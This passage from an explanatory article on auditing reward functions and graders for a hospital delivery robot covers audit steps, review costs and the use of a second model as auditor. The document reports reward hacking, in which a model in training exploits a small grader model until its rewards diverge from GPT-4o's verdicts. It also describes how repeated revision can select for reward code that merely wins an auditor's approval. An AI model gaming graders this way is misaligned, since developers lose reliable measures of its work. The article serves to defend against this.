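| 3. Scored trips | yes | if a trip exceeds 2.5 m/s | if a trip goes west | an hour |
| 4. Sweeps and properties | no | yes | yes | an hour |
| 5. Automated search | no | yes | yes | a day to set up, then seconds |
| 6. Distance | if the sample has bumps | hardly | hardly | up to a few hours |
| 7. Probe runs | yes | yes | if parcels go west | 17 or more training runs |
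| 8. Record | no | no | no | minutes per change |

The first four steps take about half a working day and find all three faults. Only the winner of a search needs an audit, and half a day is little time to spend on a robot that will drive around a hospital. Reward functions written by people need the same checks, so much of this work would be necessary even without automation.

The objection is stronger for graders. A developer with 10,000 of them would need 2,500 hours to spend 15 minutes on each, more than a year's work for one person. Even so, at $100 an hour each review would cost $25, about 1% of the $2,400 that Mechanize estimates is spent on computing per task in training. A reasonable compromise is to run the automated checks on every grader and have people read a random sample. If 5% of the graders are faulty, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include some. Reading a sample won't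 fix the faulty graders outside it, but it shows how common the faults are.

For a quick experiment in simulation that nobody will build on, a full audit isn't worth the trouble.

### Can a second model do it all?

A language model could carry out much of this procedure. It can list constants, suggest awkward trips and write property tests, and it can repeat this for dozens of functions. LEARN-Opt already uses models to both write and evaluate rewards, though this makes it somewhat less reliable.

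A model in training can also learn to exploit a model that grades its work. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a small model trained to check maths answers as the grader during reinforcement learning. After about 450 training steps, the grader's rewards diverged from the verdicts of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and performance as judged by GPT-4o fell steeply towards the end. A rule-based checker stayed stable.

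If a model keeps revising its reward code until an auditing model approves it, the process selects for code that gets approved, which may still have faults. A single review doesn't create this pressure, and hiding the auditing model's tests from the model that writes the code reduces it. Google Cloud similarly advises AlphaEvolve users to put the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see.

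Some of the questions also can't be answered from the code. Neither model has information about how long patients would wait for a parcel to avoid a bump, or whether the hospital has a reason to keep robots out of the west wing. A model can turn the constants into questions like these, and ordinary programs can run the tests, but someone at the hospital has to answer the questions.
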